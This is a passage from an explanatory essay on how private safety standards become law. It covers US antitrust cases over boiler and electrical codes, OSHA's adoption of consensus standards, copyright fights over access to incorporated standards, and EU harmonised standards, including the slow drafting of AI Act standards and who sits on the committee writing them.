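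Justice Powell, who dissented with two others, thought this unfair and possibly harmful. M&M had planned the scheme and benefited from it, yet had paid less than a tenth of what ASME was ordered to pay. Powell said that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone. One dishonest answer could ruin a non-profit body. He also argued that no procedure could stop a determined fraud, and that ASME might respond by refusing to answer questions at all.

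Powell had a good point about the money, though a company in Hydrolevel's position can take the manufacturer to trial instead of settling. He was too pessimistic about prevention. ASME had already begun publishing its interpretations, and it later required five people, rather than two, to review each one. Publication was probably the more important change, because a false interpretation is hard to use quietly if the company it harms can read it and object.

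The Second Circuit had found the damages excessive and ordered a new trial on the amount. The new jury awarded $1.1 million, which was tripled to $3.3 million, according to Texas A&M University. The parties were also claiming more than $4 million in lawyers' fees, and the case ended in a settlement of $4.75 million. The settlement may deter other companies from trying the same thing, but it came more than a decade after the letter, too late to save Hydrolevel.

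The lawsuit also did not address M&M's wider influence over the code. In November 1973, an M&M executive recommended keeping James on because he was skilled at getting code-making bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products". The executive called this "a planned strategy" and credited it for the company's market share of more than 70 percent. Blackmun quoted the recommendation in a footnote as evidence of how useful a committee seat could be. Nobody asked the court to decide which paragraphs of the code James had influenced, or whether his influence had made them worse.

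### 394 votes to 390

In 1980 a group of steel companies used NFPA's voting rules to keep a competing product, plastic conduit, out of the National Electrical Code. Conduit is the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors, and the code already allowed steel conduit. Plastic was cheaper and easier to bend, and Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed allowing it in the 1981 edition. One of NFPA's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting.

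Anyone could join NFPA, so the steel companies recruited new members to vote against the proposal. The Supreme Court described the effort in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). The companies signed up 230 people and spent more than $100,000 on their memberships and expenses. Allied Tube, the largest steel conduit maker, recruited 155 of them, including employees from divisions that did not sell electrical products and a sales director's wife. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, and few had the technical documents needed to follow the debate.

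The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, the other members favoured it by 390 to 164. Indian Head appealed to NFPA's board, which decided that the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them. ICC's rule that only government members cast the final vote on building codes would have stopped this tactic, because a company's sales staff could not have voted.

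The steel companies argued that burning plastic conduit could give off toxic fumes. The concern had some basis, since the next edition of the code, in 1984, allowed plastic conduit only in buildings of less than three storeys. But the companies had not tried to win the argument at the meeting. A jury found that Allied had subverted NFPA's process and awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in damages, before tripling.

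Allied's main defence relied on another 1961 decision, *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight*. The Supreme Court had held that companies did not violate the Sherman Act by campaigning for laws that would hurt their competitors. Railroads could therefore lobby for restrictions on trucks, however selfish their motives. Allied argued that the same immunity should cover votes at NFPA. Many states and cities adopted the electrical code with little or no change, so influencing the code was the most practical way to influence the law.

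This is a serious argument, because the state legislature's vote could be close to a formality. The Supreme Court rejected it by seven votes to two. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, reasoned that the law can presume a legislature acts for the public, whereas NFPA's voters included companies with a financial interest in excluding competitors. No government had given NFPA official authority, and it did not acquire any just because governments often copied its work. If intending to influence the law were enough for immunity, competitors could fix prices and claim immunity by saying they hoped a regulator would adopt those prices.

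The code also affected the market without any legislature's involvement. UL normally would not list a product that failed to meet the code. Many insurers would not cover a building that violated it, and many contractors and inspectors avoided products that fell outside it. Indian Head's damages covered only these market effects. A contractor's refusal to use its conduit could reduce its sales even in a town that had not adopted the 1981 edition.

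Justice White, in dissent, worried that the threat of lawsuits would drive manufacturers off the committees and deprive the codes of the people who best understood the products. The majority tried to address this by distinguishing persuasion from packing. A manufacturer can still present accurate evidence and argue for its own product, but it risks liability if it packs the meeting with voters who share its financial interest. This distinction is workable when the recruits have walkie-talkies, but harder to apply to a company that fills committee seats with competent engineers over 20 years.

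However, the decision did not make the steel companies pay for sales that Indian Head lost when governments adopted the code. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered that kind of loss in *Sessions Tank Liners v. Joor Manufacturing* (1994). Sessions repaired leaking underground tanks by lining them. It sued Joor, a tank maker that had helped add a requirement to a model fire code that owners remove leaking tanks instead. The court ruled for Joor because local governments' decisions to enforce the code had caused Sessions's losses. A private standard can therefore become harder to challenge under antitrust law once it becomes binding.

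### When no competitor has a reason to sue

Antitrust law works best when a standard or a decision under it shuts out a competitor. Radiant, the foreign boiler factories, Hydrolevel and Indian Head all had products to sell and could point to lost customers, and the three American companies had enough at stake to pay for a lawsuit. A court could give a remedy without deciding how safe a boiler or a building should be. Lumbard called the question of whose cut-off was better "obviously irrelevant" to the Hydrolevel appeal. The Supreme Court said the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation that had reasonable support on safety grounds.

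Suppose instead that every cut-off manufacturer on ASME's subcommittee had wanted a weaker rule, one that let the fuel run until the water was two inches below the glass. They could all have sold cheaper devices without losing sales to one another. The people living and working near the boilers would have borne the risk, and they had no product to exclude and probably did not know that the committee existed. An injured tenant could sue the manufacturer for negligence and argue, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, that the whole trade had been careless, but only after an explosion, and winning would not change the code.

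Antitrust law can sometimes be used against an agreement to keep safety or quality low. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled by accepting a court order. A court can order companies to compete, but the Sherman Act gives it no obvious way to decide how clean an exhaust or how reliable a boiler cut-off should be. It is also hard to distinguish an agreement to keep safety or quality low from ordinary committee work, in which competitors are supposed to meet and agree on a minimum.

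Lawsuits cannot show how often private committees produce weak standards, since they start only when someone has a legal claim. The political scientist Ross Cheit studied the question more directly in *Setting Safety Standards* (1990), comparing private and federal standards for the same four hazards: explosions in grain elevators, fires on aircraft, woodstoves, and gas heaters with no flue. He found that neither the private bodies nor the government agencies did better every time. The private bodies tended to act earlier and keep revising their standards, while the agencies tended to act later and then leave their rules unchanged.

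For woodstoves, the private standard required more than the federal rule. UL tested how hot a stove made the walls and floor around it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission mainly required manufacturers to give buyers information, such as how far from a wall to install the stove.

For grain elevators, the government was stricter on the most disputed point. Grain dust that settles on floors and beams can feed a violent explosion, but removing it costs money. In 1987 the federal workplace safety agency required elevators to act when dust in the most dangerous areas was more than an eighth of an inch deep. The grain industry challenged the rule in court. Elevator owners shared an interest in a looser rule, so this dispute is closer to the problem that antitrust law misses than anything in the Hydrolevel case.

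Four pairs are not enough to show how often private standards are too weak, but they count against the idea that industry committees always settle for the least that their members will accept. They also show that the private and public standards influenced each other. The gas heaters, for example, could use up the oxygen in a closed room and produce carbon monoxide. In 1978 the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed banning them, but it later decided to require a sensor that shuts the heater off when oxygen runs low. The private standard came to include the same sensor, and in 1984 the commission withdrew its rule. The private standard was strong enough to replace the federal one, but the manufacturers had written it knowing that the government might ban their product.

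## Private standards in federal regulation, and who owns the text, 1971–2026

In the spring of 1971 the federal government turned a large body of private standards into law within weeks. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 had created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and Congress wanted the agency to have rules to enforce from the start. Under section 6(a) of the act, which OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards* reproduces, the Secretary of Labor had two years to adopt "any national consensus standard", unless he determined that it would not improve safety or health. If two standards conflicted, he had to choose the more protective one.

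A national consensus standard had to come from a nationally recognised standards body whose procedures showed that the people affected had reached "substantial agreement" and that different views had been heard. That agreement replaced ordinary federal rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and answers them. The D.C. Circuit (2020), a federal appeals court, quotes the Senate's explanation that the country needed rules quickly, and ones "with which industry is familiar".

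The senators knew that many of these standards were poor. Harter, a government lawyer who had co-chaired President Ford's task force on OSHA, quotes the same Senate report in the 1977 article *In Search of OSHA*. The report called a large proportion of the standards "seriously out of date" and said many were only "the lowest common denominator of acceptance by interested private groups". Congress expected OSHA to improve them later.

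The act took effect on 28 April 1971, and on 29 May the Labor Department published OSHA's first package of rules, *National Consensus Standards and Established Federal Standards*. Most of the rules became binding that August. They came from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), NFPA and older federal rules, many of which applied to government contractors. The package included provisions of the 1968 National Electrical Code, so employers in Kansas now had to follow parts of a code that the state's supreme court had refused to enforce in 1919.

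### "Should" and "shall"

Voluntary standards contain both requirements and recommendations. In an ANSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. In its 1971 notice, the Labor Department encouraged employers to follow the recommendations but said it had not adopted them.

That was not true of all the rules it published. OSHA's *Revocation of Advisory and Repetitive Standards* (1984) acknowledges that the agency had copied some "should" provisions word for word and changed "should" to "shall" in others. For example, ANSI had advised employers to put guardrails on certain platforms more than 10 feet high, and OSHA required them.

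OSHA at first maintained that both "shall" and "should" created a legal duty. Employers replied that section 6(a) let OSHA adopt standards only as the committees had written them, and most appeals courts agreed. In 1977 the Tenth Circuit refused to enforce the guardrail rule because OSHA had changed "should" to "shall". A year later the Third Circuit held that a "should" provision was only advice, because the people who wrote it had agreed only to recommend it. The courts' reasoning is hard to fault, since Congress had let OSHA skip public comment because a committee had already reached agreement, and no committee had agreed to make these provisions compulsory.

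The advisory provisions then hindered OSHA's use of the act's general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. OSHA had been citing "should" provisions to prove that a hazard was recognised. In 1980 the independent commission that hears employers' appeals ruled that OSHA could not use the clause against a hazard while a "should" provision covered it. An unenforceable rule could therefore protect an employer from a prosecution that would have been possible without the rule.

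In February 1984 OSHA revoked 153 provisions, including the guardrail rule. It kept another 41 because they gave useful guidance or because a binding rule made no sense without them. One of these was the note to the noise table giving a 140-decibel limit for sudden sounds. Twelve of the 58 commenters wanted OSHA to turn all the advice into requirements instead, but doing so would have taken ordinary rulemaking because the two-year shortcut had expired in 1973.

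### Ice, ladders and toilet seats

Some rules that OSHA could enforce were ridiculous. One prohibited employees from putting ice in drinking water. Harter traces it to an industry standard for men who cut ice on ponds, where the ice was likely to be contaminated. OSHA's editors had removed the words that limited the standard to those men, so the ban applied nationwide.

The ladder standard was written for ladder manufacturers, so it filled 22 pages of fine print and included the Latin names of acceptable woods. The rule for grinding machines required the rest that supports the workpiece to be an eighth of an inch from the wheel, even when a rest that close would obstruct a large piece. According to Harter, OSHA issued 6,400 citations for breaches of that rule in one year.

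Under the voluntary system, a company could ignore a provision that was obsolete or did not fit its work. Once the provision was law, an inspector who saw a violation had to issue a citation. Fines for violations that were not serious averaged about $25, which annoyed employers without giving them much reason to comply.

OSHA revoked many of these rules in October 1978. Marshall (1981), in *The Labor Department in The Carter Administration*, his report as outgoing Secretary of Labor, puts the number at 928 provisions, or roughly a tenth of the words in OSHA's standards. Regulation's *Limits of OSHA Reform* (1979) lists some of them, including requirements for split toilet seats and coat hooks on lavatory doors, and a limit on knotholes in wooden ladders.

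Resources' *Workplace Hazards* calls it ironic that business critics attacked rules that trade associations had drafted. This is less strange than it sounds, because a committee writing voluntary standards can include every good practice its members think of and rely on readers to use their judgment. The members would probably have argued much harder over requirements for toilet seats if they had expected a federal inspector to check them.

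### Old limits and old editions

It was much easier to adopt a standard in 1971 than to replace it later. OSHA's first package limited benzene, a solvent, to 10 parts per million of workplace air, a figure from a 1969 consensus standard. OSHA did not have to prove that the number was right. When it tried to lower the limit to 1 part per million in 1978, it had to go through ordinary rulemaking and defend the result in court. In 1980, as Marshall recounts, the Supreme Court agreed that OSHA had not made an adequate finding of significant risk. The limit of 10 parts per million stayed in place until 1987.

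Limits could change faster when the evidence was strong. The 1971 table allowed up to 500 parts per million of vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic. In 1974, after liver cancer appeared among exposed workers, OSHA issued a much stricter standard (OSHA, 2009). But few chemicals cause a cluster of deaths that doctors can so easily connect to one workplace.

In 1989 OSHA tried to revise hundreds of exposure limits at once, and in 1992 the Eleventh Circuit threw out the whole rule because the agency had not shown a significant risk for each substance. By November 2015, according to ISHN's *OSHA* (2015), 95 percent of the limits still dated from 1971. The head of OSHA called them "dangerously out of date".

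Most of OSHA's chemical exposure limits come from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a private association. The government had already applied that list to its contractors, so OSHA adopted it in 1971 as an existing federal standard. The association states that its values are not intended for use as legal standards. OSHA warns employers that many of its limits do not adequately protect workers, and it publishes newer limits beside them that employers are not required to follow.

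Some federal rules kept citing standards after their publishers had withdrawn them. One OSHA rule accepted oil tanks built to a 1951 petroleum industry specification, which the publisher had withdrawn in 1974 and no longer supplied to the public. Tank builders who could not get the text had other ways to comply, and OSHA (2005) eventually revoked the reference. OSHA also removed a 1942 standard for drinking fountains that its publisher had withdrawn in 1972. Every recommendation in that standard used "should", according to OSHA's *Safety and health standards*, so nobody could have enforced it.

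Equipment can be up to date even when a regulation cites an old edition of a standard. OSHA's rule for forklifts still requires new trucks to meet ANSI's 1969 design standard, which the drafters had revised 12 times by 2020. But OSHA's *Powered Industrial Trucks Design Standard Update* (2022) reports that manufacturers usually follow newer editions, so a truck built in 1990 would typically meet the 1988 edition. Buyers want current designs, and a manufacturer that ignored 50 years of improvements would have trouble defending itself in a negligence case. Outdated chemical limits are probably more dangerous. Some large companies set stricter limits for their own plants, but a worker may not fall ill until decades after the exposure, and customers put much less pressure on the employer.

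### From a committee's vote to a federal rule

Congress extended the preference for private standards to the whole government in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which became law in March 1996. Federal agencies must use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses its own standard instead must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget. Unlike section 6(a), the 1995 act does not let agencies skip ordinary rulemaking.

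The Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-119 tells agencies how to apply the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act. Its criteria of openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus cover how a committee works, not whether the committee's standard is safe or up to date. The agency still has to judge the standard's contents, including the costs and benefits. It can also choose a standard from a body that does not meet the criteria, such as a consortium of companies, if that standard suits its purpose better.

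OSHA's attempt to replace the 1969 forklift standard shows the steps by which a voluntary standard can become binding. The ANSI-accredited Industrial Truck Standards Development Foundation wrote the 2020 edition. For such a standard, a committee votes and answers objections, and ANSI then checks that the committee followed the required procedure. At that point the new edition bound only people who had agreed to it in a contract.

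In February 2022 OSHA proposed incorporating the 2020 edition, along with newer standards for driverless trucks and rough-terrain forklifts. It also proposed to accept trucks built to other designs if the employer could show that they protected workers at least as well. A proposal like this has to summarise the private text and explain how people can obtain it. Anyone could comment until 17 May.

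The next step is a final rule, which needs approval from the Director of the Federal Register, the official in charge of the government's daily record of regulations. The Freedom of Information Act treats an outside text as if the government had printed it there, provided that the text is "reasonably available" to the people it affects and the Director approves. The agency must identify the title, date, edition and publisher, and state where people can inspect a copy. The Director's approval covers only that edition, so the reference is static. OSHA's *Standards Improvement Project-Phase III* (2011), for instance, records that approval of the listed publications took effect on 8 July 2011. Once the rule takes effect, inspectors can enforce the private text like any other part of the rule.

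The forklift update has not reached that stage. In its 2026 regulatory agenda, posted in July, the government moved the update to the list of long-term actions. J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* explains that this means OSHA does not expect to act on it within 12 months. The procedure meets the Kansas court's 1919 objection to private lawmaking, but it also leaves a 57-year-old design standard in force when officials have other priorities.

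### Paying to read the law

A standard can count as "reasonably available" even if people have to pay for it. In 2014 the Office of the Federal Register turned down a request to require free online access to every incorporated standard. A citizen can buy a copy from the publisher or inspect one at a government office, though inspection is not much help to someone who lives far away. Many standards bodies also let people read incorporated standards on their websites, but usually don't let them print or copy the text.

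The standards bodies rely on copyright to protect their sales. Peter Veeck, who ran a website about north Texas, challenged that protection by posting the building codes of two small towns, Anna and Savoy. Both had adopted a model code written by the Southern Building Code Congress International, one of the three regional associations that set up ICC. Veeck had bought the code on disk and copied it despite the publisher's warning.

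In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), a divided Fifth Circuit ruled for Veeck. The association kept its copyright in the model code as a model, but once a town enacted the text, anyone could publish it as that town's law. The majority relied on nineteenth-century decisions holding that nobody can own the law. It also reasoned that a town's law is a fact that people can report accurately only by using its exact words. The dissenters worried about who would pay for future codes. The majority thought builders and officials needed the codes enough to keep producing them.

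The court limited its decision to model codes, which it distinguished from standards that a law merely cites, such as a test method for steel. That left most of the standards in federal regulations in doubt.

Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit organisation, tested that question by posting hundreds of incorporated standards online. ASTM, NFPA and a society of heating and cooling engineers sued it in 2013. Ten years later, according to the Reporters Committee's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc*, the D.C. Circuit held in *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* that non-commercial publication of incorporated standards was fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts deciding fair use weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the owner's market. The publishers struggled to show market harm because they had no economic analysis showing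 that years of free posting had reduced their sales.

Under *Veeck*, anyone may copy an enacted model code. The fair use decision leaves the copyright in place, and fair use depends on the facts of each case, so a website that charged for copies could not be sure of winning. The Supreme Court has not settled the matter. In 2020 it held that legislators and judges cannot claim copyright in what they write as part of their official duties, but ASTM's committee members have no such duties.

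### UpCodes

The company UpCodes publishes building codes online. Anyone with a free account can read them, and paying customers get extra features such as notes and AI tools. In 2024 it posted ten ASTM standards that ICC's 2018 building code incorporates. Philadelphia had adopted that code, so builders there had to comply with the standards even though the city had not named each one itself.

ASTM asked for a preliminary injunction ordering UpCodes to take the standards down while the case went on. The trial court refused, and the Third Circuit upheld that decision in April 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) sets out the appeals court's reasoning. ASTM publishes standards to tell industry about good practice, whereas UpCodes publishes them to tell people what the law requires, which it can only do by copying the whole text. That includes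 the advisory parts, which the court thought could help readers understand the mandatory ones. UpCodes's profit motive did not outweigh these points, because customers pay for its tools and can read the standards free.

The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* objects that the court confused UpCodes's stated mission with its actual use of the text. The objection has some force, because a Philadelphia builder who needs the edition cited in the 2018 code would read ASTM's or UpCodes's copy for the same reason, and the court accepted that one could replace the other.

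The court was less certain whether UpCodes's postings would hurt ASTM's sales. ASTM had already updated nine of the ten standards, and UpCodes posted only the older editions that were still law, so professionals who wanted the latest practice might keep buying from ASTM. The judges did not know what share of ASTM's revenue came from incorporated standards, and they acknowledged that a serious loss could harm the public if ASTM stopped updating its work. Law360's *American Society for Testing and Materials v. UpCodes, Inc. et al* reports the decision under the headline "No Infringement", but the court decided only that UpCodes was likely to win.

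### Who should pay for the drafting

Standards bodies argue that selling standards makes users, rather than taxpayers, pay for them. The bodies usually don't pay committee members, but they do pay for staff, meetings and publishing. If sales fell, they might raise membership fees or ask manufacturers for more money. That would make it harder for small firms and consumer groups to join committees, and make the committees more dependent on the companies they are supposed to restrain. This risk is the best argument for letting the bodies charge, because it concerns the quality of the rules as well as the bodies' income.

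Supporters of free access reply that people have to obey the law whether or not they can afford a copy. Reed Smith's *When standards become law, fair use kicks in* adds that free access helps contractors comply, inspectors enforce the rules, and journalists and advocates criticise them. A tenant who wants to know whether a landlord broke the fire code will seldom buy a copy. The people who most need standards to be drafted independently are among the least likely to pay for them.

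Free access to the legal text looks like the better rule, at least for old editions, where the funding argument is weakest. When a regulation cites a standard from 1969, its publisher can lose little from a free copy, since few people would buy it except to check the law. The funding argument is stronger where a state uses dynamic reference, as Minnesota does for boilers, because the free text would be the edition the publisher is trying to sell. Governments could avoid the conflict by paying publishers for the right to post what they adopt. NIST's framework for AI risks does not raise the problem, because a federal agency wrote it and anyone can download it free.

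Publishers have instead asked Congress to pass the Pro Codes bill, under which an incorporated standard would keep its copyright if its publisher let the public read it online for free. That would give most readers what they need, and it would make free access a condition of keeping the copyright, whereas publishers now mostly provide it voluntarily. But librarians and other opponents point out that the publisher could still decide who may copy the law, print it or build a better tool for searching it. It is also unclear how much the bill would change, since the D.C. and Third Circuits protected copying even while assuming the copyright was valid.

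A majority of the House of Representatives voted for the bill in July 2024, but it needed two-thirds under the fast-track procedure. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. The EU's highest court took the opposite approach in 2024, when it ordered free access to several harmonised standards.

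## European harmonised standards, from product safety to the AI Act, 1985–2026

In May 1985 the governments of the European Community, which later became the EU, adopted a "New Approach" to product law. They had been writing technical details into the legislation itself, and some texts took years because every government had to agree. Under the New Approach, legislation would state only the essential requirements for a product, and private standards bodies would write the details in harmonised standards. A product that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as the presumption of conformity. A manufacturer may ignore the standard, but must then show in another way that its product complies.

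The first law of this kind, passed in 1987, dealt with simple pressure vessels such as compressed-air tanks. A 1997 directive extended the method to boilers. It requires protection against overheating, for example by limiting the heat input or controlling the water level. It also allows the pressure to exceed the permitted maximum only briefly and by no more than ten percent. European boiler standards, rather than the directive, specify where to fit a low-water cut-off and how fast it has to act. A company in Hydrolevel's position could therefore, in theory, ignore a hostile committee and prove independently that its cut-off prevents overheating.

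In practice, this freedom is often limited, because a manufacturer that departs from the standard has to pay for its own evidence of compliance and persuade customers who expect to see the standard's number. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, wrote in a September 2025 letter to the Commission about AI standards that following a harmonised standard can be the only practical way to demonstrate compliance (*How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

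### From a request to the Official Journal

Three private bodies write harmonised standards: CEN, CENELEC (for electrical products) and ETSI (for telecommunications). The European Commission, the EU's executive, starts the process by sending one or more of them a request that lists the standards it wants and the legal requirements those standards should cover. The bodies can refuse. If CEN or CENELEC accepts, national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN appoint experts to the working groups that write the drafts.

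A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where anyone may comment through a national body. The national bodies then hold a formal vote. Voting by country makes it harder to repeat what the steel companies did in 1980, when they packed one NFPA meeting with 230 recruits. To block a European standard on plastic conduit, they would have had to win over national committees in several countries. But companies sit on those committees, so a large firm with staff across Europe can still try to influence many of them.

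The Commission then compares the standard with its request and with the law. In a February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it checks, for example, whether a standard is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether its tests are reproducible. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference, but not its text, in the EU's Official Journal. Only this citation creates the presumption of conformity. As with a static reference, a new edition does not carry the presumption until the Commission cites it too.

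The Commission cannot rewrite a standard's technical content, but it can refuse to cite the standard. After the Commission cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can object that it does not meet the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### *James Elliott* and the right to read a standard

A dispute over crushed stone led the EU's Court of Justice to decide the legal status of harmonised standards. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin using stone from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings later cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder spent about €1.5 million on repairs and sued Irish Asphalt. A harmonised standard covered that kind of stone, so Ireland's supreme court asked whether the Court of Justice had the power to interpret the standard.

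In October 2016, the Court of Justice held in James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because such a standard is part of EU law even though a private body writes it and nobody has to follow it. The judges reasoned that the Commission requests and monitors the work, that the standard gives effect to requirements in legislation, and that it has legal effects only after the Commission publishes its reference. However, the presumption of conformity did not settle the builder's contract claim against its stone supplier, because Irish sales law still determined whether the stone was good enough.

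In the plastic conduit case, by contrast, the US Supreme Court had treated NFPA as a private association with no official authority. The European court made the Commission, a public institution, responsible for supervising the private drafters, and referred to its "detailed monitoring". The Commission has since issued new guidance on checking standards and tightened its oversight of the drafting. This probably makes bad standards less likely, but it also gives the Commission more reasons to send a draft back.

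If harmonised standards are part of EU law, people have a strong argument for being able to read them. Public.Resource.Org, the nonprofit that posted American standards online, and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the Commission for four standards. Three dealt with chemicals in toys and the fourth with a test for nickel, which can cause skin allergies. The Commission refused to release them, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal.

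In March 2024 the Court of Justice overruled both the Commission and the General Court. It found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards, since people may need them to find out what the law requires of a product or whether a company has complied. The Court did not decide whether standards can be protected by copyright. In Europe a member of the public can ask the Commission for a cited standard, while an American website that copies a standard incorporated into law must still rely on fair use as a defence.

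European standards bodies worry about sales for the same reasons as their American counterparts. Many harmonised standards also come from international ones, whose publishers want to sell copies too. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), an article for the open-source group OpenForum Europe, lists access and its effect on the use of international standards among the reasons for reforming the system.

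### What the AI Act leaves to the drafters

The AI Act, adopted in June 2024, applies the New Approach to software. Its most detailed requirements concern "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in products like machinery, and systems used in eight listed areas, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Under Article 40, summarised in the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, high-risk systems that meet a cited standard receive the presumption of conformity. General-purpose models have separate duties, which a code of practice covers for now.

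Many of those requirements are vaguer than the ones for boilers. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the risk that remains after precautions must be "acceptable". The act does not specify, for example, how many good candidates software that ranks job applicants may wrongly reject, or how much its results may differ between men and women. A standard that set these limits would determine much of what the law means in practice.

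Legislators have left difficult judgments to standards committees before. The safety factor of 5 in the 1914 boiler code reflected a judgment about how much risk to accept, but everyone agreed that boiler explosions were bad. People disagree, partly on moral grounds, about what counts as fair treatment of job applicants. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, therefore argues that legislators should not use standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), BEUC also asks for laws specific enough to leave the standards bodies little discretion.

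This argument is persuasive for thresholds but less so for methods of measurement. Engineers and statisticians are better placed than members of parliament to specify how to test hiring software for bias, but how much bias is acceptable is a political choice. The technical and political questions are hard to separate, though, because the choice of measure affects which systems pass. Software can select equal shares of male and female applicants and still reject qualified women more often than qualified men, so it could pass one test of bias and fail another.

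Standards also affect who checks a system. For most uses in the eight areas, including hiring, the company assesses its own compliance. For certain biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, it needs an outside assessor unless it has applied the harmonised standards covering the act's requirements, or an official substitute. A weak standard for these systems could therefore lower the requirements and also let companies avoid an independent check.

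### Two missed deadlines and a first standard

The Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, a year before the act was final. The request covered ten subjects, according to The European Files. Six concerned the AI system itself: accuracy, robustness, security, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. The other four were data, risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The two bodies accepted and gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in 2021.

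The committee missed both deadlines for the standards, first April and then August 2025. The April deadline was never realistic because it gave the drafters less than two years, and the legislation was still changing during the first year. A European standard takes six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

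The drafts had problems besides timing. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of them, and the European Commission reports that they found faults with the standards' level of technical detail, scope and structure, and with how they fitted together. These faults were serious with a deadline two months away. In 2025 the Commission also replaced its original request with one based on the final text of the act.

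The committee also could not simply adopt existing international standards. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, as a way to meet the act's quality management requirement because its concept of risk and overall aim differed from the act's.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures to speed up the work. They let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts and let a standard skip the formal vote if national bodies had approved it at the enquiry stage. This saved months but gave other members fewer chances to object to late changes. A consumer group that could spare one expert for one meeting a month would have found it even harder to keep up.

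The first standard to complete this process was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC published it in the summer of 2026, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, an article on a German data protection site. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that on 19 October the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal. The citation came almost three and a half years after the request.

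EN 18286 is a process standard for meeting Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a documented quality management system. A provider needs written procedures for designing and testing the system, managing data, monitoring the product after sale and reporting serious incidents. It also has to set out which managers and staff are responsible for what. A company selling hiring software would have to record who tests it, how often and with what results. Article 17 does not specify how accurate the software has to be.

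Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chairman, had warned that standards bodies tend to focus on processes rather than outcomes, which "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder" (quoted in Euronews, 2025). An auditor can confirm that a company tested for bias every month without knowing whether the test was any good. A system could therefore discriminate and still carry the CE mark, which shows that the manufacturer declares it compliant with EU law.

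EN 18286, on quality management, seems to be the only standard from the request that the Commission has cited so far. The standards on risk management, data quality and bias, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment are still pending. These include most of the standards that could set measurable requirements for an AI system itself. Quality management probably came first because companies in other industries have used similar systems for decades, so the committee had well-known models to adapt.

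### Who sits on the committee

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55 percent of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and 9 percent for civil society organisations. The group concluded that the industry was writing its own rules.

The official membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, so the researchers had to work that out themselves. Grouping consultants with companies is reasonable if their clients are technology firms, but some may have had other clients or none. The count also gives every member equal weight, although someone who writes half of a draft has more influence than someone who only reads the emails.

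The national bodies, rather than the experts, cast the formal votes. Corporate Europe Observatory looked at three of these bodies and found that corporate interests supplied 56 percent of the AI experts in France, 50 percent in the UK and 58 percent in the Netherlands, Euronews reports. The UK's standards body remained a member of CEN after Brexit. These figures are more useful than the committee total because the national committees help decide how each country votes, but three countries are a small sample of CEN's membership.

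The European Commission responded with a different count, from a questionnaire that a group within JTC 21 sent the experts in March 2025. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half. The two counts may be compatible. In Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, about 64 of the 143 people were from outside companies and consultancies, and 72 would be a majority. If eight of the consultants had described themselves as independent, the same group would have produced both results.

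Nobody outside the process can check whether this explains the difference, because the results are on an online platform that requires a login. The Commission's summary does not give the number of experts who answered. It also combines four very different groups, so it does not show how many people represented workers or consumers.

Civil society has a larger role here than on the committee that wrote the 1914 boiler code, where nobody represented the people who worked beside boilers. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for risk management and quality management. The environmental organisation ECOS mostly observes. The EU gives these four organisations about €4.2 million a year between them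 for all their standards work, from toys to batteries. The Commission acknowledges that they still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

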